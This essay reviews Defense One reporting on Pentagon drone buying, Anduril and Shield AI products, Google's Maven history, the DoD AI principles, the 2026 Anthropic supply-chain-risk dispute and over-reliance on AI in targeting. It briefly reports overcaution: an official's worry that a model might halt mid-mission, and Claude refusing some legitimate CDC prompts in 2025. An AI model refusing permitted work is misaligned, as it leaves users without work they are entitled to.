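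The Pentagon has been buying drones on a much larger scale than it did under Replicator. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, reported plans to buy about 60,000 from the winners of one competition. Tucker covered the larger plan in Defense One's *How the Pentagon plans to spend $50 billion on drone warfare* (2026). The DAWG requested $50 billion, more than 200 times its 2026 budget, which must therefore have been under $250 million. James Mazol, a senior research official, told reporters that some of the money would buy existing drones in bulk and some would help new companies develop theirs and increase production. Tucker's 2024 question will seem less premature if Congress approves even a fifth of the request and startups win much of the business.

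The same article has the best evidence on Tucker's worry about competition. Donovan, by then head of US Southern Command, said he did not want one company to build the data network for his drones. He told vendors that a product that is good "only if you use my service stack" is unacceptable. Many companies still compete to make drones and the software that flies them. A single supplier would have more power in the layer that connects everything, which Anduril wants to own.

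### Anduril's headset

In February 2025, Anduril announced that it would take over from Microsoft the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), an Army headset that overlays digital information on what a soldier sees. In Defense One's *With IVAS takeover, Anduril looks to build out human-machine ‘ecosystem’* (2025), Tucker quoted Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, who told CNBC that such headsets would be "the portal" through which troops control autonomous weapons and sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Tucker also quoted a blog post in which Luckey promised to let soldiers "surpass the limitations of human form and cognition".

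Luckey's claims were not test results, and the only other person Tucker cited was an anonymous source who said that the Pentagon largely supported the transfer. But Tucker compared Luckey's claims with the program's history. Microsoft had won the work in 2018 with a version of its HoloLens 2 headset. Soldiers found the early models uncomfortable and had trouble with their peripheral vision, and some users had eyestrain and nausea. Hardware and software problems delayed the first fielding in 2021. A redesigned model, IVAS 1.2, improved the weight distribution and sensors but narrowed the display's field of view from 70 degrees to 60.

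The Army approved the transfer in April 2025, making Anduril responsible for getting the headsets to work. The program could be worth up to $22 billion, but for fiscal 2025 the Army requested $255 million for 3,162 headsets, or about $80,000 each.

### Ghost Shark

On April 22, 2024, Tucker wrote about Ghost Shark, an uncrewed Anduril submarine that Australia has paid for. The headline cited the company's claim that Australia got the vehicle "far faster" than the US Navy could have. The Australian program started in mid-2022, and the government unveiled the first prototype in April 2024.

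Anduril had a committed customer for the project from early on, unlike the usual startup that builds at its own risk. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) described the project as jointly developed and funded, and Janes reported that the company and the government each put in A$70 million.

In September 2025 Australia ordered a fleet of Ghost Shark submarines for A$1.7 billion (about US$1.1 billion). Ocean News' *Ghost Shark Moves from Prototype to Fleet in Three Years* reported that production was under way. Anduril says it delivered "ahead of schedule and on budget". The order makes the claim about the schedule credible, since the navy had followed the prototypes for three years and chose to buy more. Performance is harder to judge, because an Anduril executive declined to give Janes the specifications on the grounds that they are classified. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far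 the submarine travels, how quiet it is or how often it fails.

### Shield AI's V-BAT in Ukraine

The V-BAT is a nine-foot surveillance drone that takes off vertically and costs about $1 million. Tucker reported in Defense One's *US-made jam-resistant drones helped Ukrainians cut through Russia EW* (2024) that Ukrainian special operators had used it near Dnipro that August after Russian jamming defeated their other reconnaissance drones. It flew 100 kilometers past the front line and found Russian Buk air-defense missiles, which the Ukrainians then destroyed with rockets.

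Tucker's main witness was Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president and co-founder, who said he had watched the operation. But Tucker had more than Tseng's word. Defense One had obtained a Ukrainian military report on jamming tests in June, which found that the drone could work where others could not. A Ukrainian operator had also confirmed Tseng's account to the Wall Street Journal. Tucker added that Tseng had testified to Congress about the mission, which is only the same witness again. (He dated the hearing to August, while Janes gives September 16.)

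A year later, Mathews reported what Tseng had left out. The first V-BATs that Shield AI sent to Ukraine could not cope with jamming because they lacked Hivemind, the company's piloting software, which engineers needed about eight months to add. Mathews also reviewed Ukrainian documents that supported the claims about the later tests, including a two-day trial in which seven jammers failed to bring the drone down. Two reporters have now seen Ukrainian documents supporting the central claim, so this is the best supported of the three product stories.

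There is less evidence about what followed. Shield AI says V-BATs flew more than 35 missions in 2025 and identified over 200 Russian targets. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Surpasses 130 V-BAT Sorties in Ukraine* gives a higher number, but it counts sorties, and a mission may take several. Both counts come from the company. In April 2025 Russia struck a Kyiv hangar that Shield AI's staff had left two weeks earlier, which suggests the Russians took the drone seriously.

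Shield AI had sent only about 16 V-BATs to Ukraine by late 2025, most of them paid for by European allies, while Ukraine was losing roughly 10,000 drones a month to electronic warfare, according to DroneXL's *US AI-Powered Drones Prove Their Worth in Ukraine* (2024). The V-BAT is specialized for long flights behind the lines, and at $1 million each it cannot replace the cheap drones that units lose every day.

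During a US Navy test in 2024, Shield AI's V-BAT drone tipped over, and a service member who grabbed it lost the tips of three fingers in the propeller. Navy investigators found that the company's briefing lacked adequate emergency instructions and that its tip-over training included no hands-on practice. Shield AI grounded the drone for two weeks and blames the resulting contract delays for its missed 2025 revenue target. It has since added practical training and a way to launch and land the V-BAT without anyone standing nearby.

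### The older contractors respond

By September 2025, established firms were investing in startups. In Defense One's *The Pentagon’s new startup focus is pushing established companies*, Tucker linked the change to Hegseth's orders to buy more commercial technology. Booz Allen, which has worked for the Air Force since 1947, had tripled its planned investment in young companies to $300 million. One of those companies, Firestorm Labs, makes drones with 3D printers housed in a container that troops can take to the front. Northrop Grumman was offering outside developers use of its Vanguard test aircraft, which can fly with or without a pilot. Northrop handles flight operations and safety, and the startups write the software.

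Tucker also described lobbying by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It wanted Congress to write the preference for commercial products into law and to weaken the advantage that past federal contractors have in new competitions. One of its advisers told him that a company with a superior product had decided not to bid because of the paperwork, but did not name the company. Tucker reported that the firm has a fund aimed at government contracts, but he did not mention that it has invested in Shield AI or that one of its partners sits on Shield AI's board.

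The startups need the older firms too. Mathews reported that Shield AI was working with eight of the military's 25 main contractors by the end of 2025 and wants half of its revenue to come from its Hivemind software by 2028. Hivemind has flown on aircraft including a General Atomics combat drone and a Kratos target drone, but these demonstrations brought in little money. Shield AI still has to persuade the contractors, and then the Pentagon, to buy the software for aircraft it does not build.

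## Who sets the limits on military AI, the companies or the Pentagon?

Unlike Anduril and Shield AI, Google was not founded to supply the military. In April 2018, some 3,100 of its employees signed a letter urging it to leave Project Maven, the Pentagon program that used AI to find objects in drone footage. That spring, Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon’s Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* revealed that the company was also seeking JEDI, a far larger contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years to move much of the military's data to a commercial cloud. Google's leaders had kept this from their staff.

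Google said its software for Maven only flagged images for people to review. A senior defense official told Defense One that there was more to the project than Google or the Pentagon had admitted, and called it a "pathfinder" for later collaboration. At a staff meeting, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, repeated that Google would not build weapons for the Pentagon but never defined "weapon". A cloud service is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but troops can use it to find and hit targets faster. Several employees told Defense One that many colleagues would also object to such indirect support.

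The revolt led Google to let its Maven contract expire and adopt principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the JEDI competition, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles. The Pentagon lost little. Other companies carried on with Maven, and after a long legal fight the Pentagon canceled JEDI in 2021 and divided the replacement contract among four companies, including Google.

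Nextgov's author archive credits Tucker with four of Defense One's 2026 articles on military AI. It does not list a 2019 article on the Pentagon's AI principles, a February 2025 article on Google or the JEDI report, so his authorship of those three is unconfirmed. He may still have written them, since the archive covers mostly recent work.

### Five principles

The fight over Maven pushed the Pentagon to write its own rules. It gave the job to the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In October 2019 the board approved the five principles in its *AI Principles*.

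"Responsible" means that people exercise appropriate levels of judgment and answer for what an AI system does. "Equitable" means taking deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people. A "traceable" system has data, design and methods that technicians can audit. A "reliable" one has a well-defined use and has passed rigorous tests for that use. A "governable" one can detect and avoid unintended harm, and can stop when something goes wrong.

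Defense One's *The Pentagon’s AI Ethics Draft Is Actually Pretty Good* rated the draft above the big technology companies' lists because it covered auditing and what happens when one unit borrows another's software. The article ended by suggesting that if the Pentagon ever used AI dangerously, the cause would be a failure to follow good guidelines rather than a lack of them.

The draft principles did not define "appropriate" judgment, so an officer could comply with the first principle and still act recklessly. Heather Roff, who helped write the draft, told Defense One that existing testing methods would not work for the new tools, and that this would hinder fielding them quickly.

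Defense One quoted researcher Ben Wagner, who criticized corporate ethics lists for being voluntary. It acknowledged that the Pentagon would be applying its list to itself, but said the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would build the principles into everyday work. The Pentagon has since merged that center into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is now under Emil Michael, whose top priority is to deploy AI widely.

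The Pentagon adopted the principles in February 2020. They fell short of what arms control advocates wanted, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman told Fortune (2020) that she worried they were "a bit of an ethics-washing project".

### Google comes back

In February 2025 Google dropped its ban on weapons work. Defense One's *What Google's return to defense AI means* predicted that companies' own bans would not hold, since a rival can always take the work. It concluded that the Pentagon, not any single company, must be the primary regulator of how the military uses AI in combat. That recommendation makes sense only if the Pentagon has rules and is willing to enforce them.

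The article also referred to "mass resignations" at Google in 2018. The protest was large, but only about a dozen of the company's tens of thousands of employees had resigned, according to press reports from May of that year.

Defense One gave most of the space to defenders of Google's decision. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said that "helping to protect America is ethical". Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, thought the original ban had probably been overzealous and that supporting national security in the right way is arguably the ethical thing to do. Google argued that democracies should lead in AI. These arguments rest on the idea that decisions about war belong to elected governments, and that if the more careful companies refuse to take part, the military will buy from less careful ones while China and Russia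 go ahead anyway.

Critics got one sentence, which mentioned unhappy employees and human-rights groups. They start from the fact that a company selling general-purpose software soon loses sight of what the buyer does with it. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google signed a deal for classified work in April 2026. Alex Turner, a scientist at its DeepMind laboratory, complained that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on language with no legal force. The public has even less information. The news site The Intercept had to sue for the records behind Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). On this view, letting the Pentagon set the limits means trusting an institution that has reasons to keep them loose and can keep them secret.

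### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 tested that trust. Tucker covered it in Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The six-page document set up seven "pace-setting projects", including one to find new ways to use AI in combat and another to use AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. It gave Michael's office 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which lets the military use a supplier's AI for any purpose the law permits.

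Tucker reported that the strategy did not mention ethical use and expressed suspicion of the idea of responsible AI. Hegseth banned models with "ideological 'tuning'" under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". But the headline's "ethics are out" overstates the article, because Hegseth did not repeal the 2020 principles and Tucker did not claim that he had.

Tucker wrote that AI would now have to meet only the ordinary legal standard for the use of force, instead of a higher one that requires "meaningful human control". That phrase is incorrect here, because it comes from campaigners and diplomats who want a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

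Suppose a commander sends out a drone to patrol a ten-kilometer square for an hour and attack any air-defense radar it finds, without anyone approving each strike. Under the directive, the commander may have exercised enough judgment by choosing the place, the time and the kind of target, and by using a weapon that has passed its tests and reviews. Many supporters of meaningful human control would also want someone watching the mission who could call off the attack.

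The directive regulates autonomous weapons but does not ban them. Tucker's wording makes the strategy look like a retreat from a stricter rule, but the Pentagon never had one. His worry that commanders will interpret the standard differently is still reasonable, because "appropriate" is at least as open to interpretation as "meaningful".

A month later, in Defense One's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’* (2026), Tucker reported that Michael had assured investors at an Amazon event that the ethics principles were still in force. In a hierarchical department, Michael said, people follow memos that the secretary has approved, "so that's not an issue". He is probably right about the formal position, but the same people would also follow the secretary's newest instruction to hurry. Michael gave no example of the principles changing or stopping a project, and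 Tucker quoted nobody outside the government who could check.

The 2025 prediction has held up well, because Michael insisted that the Pentagon's safeguards must take precedence over the companies'. The recommendation looks weaker because the principles and the directive are internal policies. A defense secretary can change them, and a use of AI can violate them and still be lawful. A supplier that has signed an "any lawful use" clause could not object to such a use. Tucker noted that Congress had passed no limits on autonomous weapons.

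### The break with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

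On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he might label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

Tucker set out both sides in his Defense One article *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). Michael objected that a supplier's restrictions make its product unpredictable, because a model might infer what the troops were doing and stop mid-mission. The Pentagon's spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons and said the Pentagon only wanted to use the tools for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's executives also cited unpredictability, saying they could not guarantee that Claude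 would perform safely in lethal operations without meaningful human supervision.

If the Pentagon didn't want to do either thing, why wouldn't it sign? Officials complained of gray areas, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), and Hegseth saw any such term as a private veto over military operations. On surveillance, Anthropic replied that existing law did not anticipate AI. Software can combine records that the government may lawfully gather one by one into a detailed profile of a person, so a promise to obey the law would not rule out what the company feared.

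The court record weakens Michael's mid-mission scenario. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and the model does not change by itself. The restrictions were only written terms. But a model can still refuse a request because of how its maker trained it. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military had a separate version with fewer limits.

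Michael also cited a phone call. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, Anthropic officials asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid, he said in Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*. He described this as "a whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders. Amodei told the Pentagon before the break that Anthropic had no objection to that use. (The article calls the raid Operation Midnight Hammer, which was the name of the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. The Venezuela raid was Operation Absolute Resolve.)

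Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on March 3. That label more typically goes to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

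### What it took to replace Claude

Before the ban, Tucker's sources said the military would need three months or longer to regain a tool as capable as Claude on its classified networks, and some said twelve months or more. Claude was the only leading model on those networks, partly because it was the easiest to run on Amazon's cloud, which the Pentagon uses heavily. Staff would have to reconfigure the data they feed into the model, change how they share data with the intelligence agencies and check that the replacement performed as expected.

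Other estimates varied with what people were counting. Swapping models takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on them takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. In a Reuters article carried by Air Force Times (2026), a contractor's chief executive said recertifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

The switch took the Pentagon about seven months, so Tucker's range was about right. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that it was nearly complete. An official had also told Tucker to expect more leading models before summer on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, when the platform had 1.7 million users, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military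 and civilian workers access*. None of these accounts gives the cost of the switch in dollars.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The first covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had illegally punished it for its criticism. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract draft on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, and had written, "I think we are very close here". The email makes it hard to believe that he considered the company a saboteur.

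The second law, from 2018, is broader. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under that law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch, but said that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

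In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, supports the Pentagon and argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a crucial supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

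On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore stands as of early December.

Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, and it has been adding more. In May, Michael promised in Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) that the military would not depend on one AI company again. The companies in the new agreements accepted "lawful operational use", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

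Suppliers still negotiate some limits. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety mechanisms, while Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, Axios reported in April. But having more suppliers makes it easier for the Pentagon to drop one that insists on a restriction. Only Congress could set a limit that binds the Pentagon and all its suppliers, and its efforts to do so had stalled as of April.

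### Models that work without a cloud

OpenAI's main technical limit is that its models for the Pentagon run only in the cloud. Its national security lead argued that autonomous weapons need software on board, so nobody could build these models into one. The limit doesn't prevent a model in a data center from proposing targets that someone then sends to a drone.

The startups in Defense One's article on military-specific AI want it to work without the cloud. An enemy can jam the connection, and Iran has targeted an Amazon data center in Bahrain. The startups usually take a smaller model, often an openly available one, train it further on military material, and run it on computers that troops can bring with them. Sherman Williams, an investor in such companies, said a model "85% as capable" that runs at the front is better than GPT-5 in a data center that troops can't reach.

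Smack Technologies, which raised $32 million, is building a model trained on military intelligence and operators' experience, and a separate set of tools for remote battlefields. Its co-founder Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operator, said that general models cannot work out which munitions need to be where, when, and with which sensors. His claim needs testing, because leading models can now write and run scheduling software. Another firm, IntelliGenesis, is working on a model that challenges its users' assumptions instead of agreeing with them.

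The four people who made this case all work for or invest in companies that would benefit, and the article contains no test results. If the products do work, the maker of a freely available model will have no contract with the military and no way to switch anything off, so the Pentagon's own rules would be the main limit.

### Is bad judgment worse than killer robots?

In March 2026 Tucker argued that the dispute over autonomous weapons was hiding a deeper problem. He wrote that commercial AI tools "might" weaken the military's ability to tell fact from fiction, a more cautious claim than the headline, *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (Defense One, 2026).

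Tucker cited a paper, which he attributed to the Air Force Research Laboratory, that warned that language models make people's reasoning more alike. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who helped write it, told him that this could discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions. Researchers at Wharton found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the answers and, in Tucker's summary, rely even on answers they know are wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with people made them more confident while "bringing them no closer to the truth".

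As Tucker describes them, none of these studies tested trained officers choosing targets, so he is making his own inference when he applies the research to the battlefield. The inference is plausible. A former senior military official told him that commanders exhaust their target lists in the first weeks of a war and then demand more targets quickly. An Anthropic official worried most that the company had never validated Claude for compiling such lists. An officer who approves each strike but has stopped checking the list is still formally in charge, but isn't exercising the "human judgment" that Directive 3000.09 requires.

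This is a reason to take both dangers equally seriously. A person who has stopped checking is a poor safeguard on any weapon. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute draws a different lesson, arguing that people control such systems mainly when they design them, and that last-minute oversight cannot reliably make up for a bad design. That view makes testing more important, and Roff had called testing the hardest of the five principles to meet.

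Tucker found little evidence that the Pentagon was keeping its AI users mentally sharp or even monitoring how AI affected them. It could test for those effects fairly easily by planting known errors in AI-generated target lists during exercises and counting how many the staff catch.
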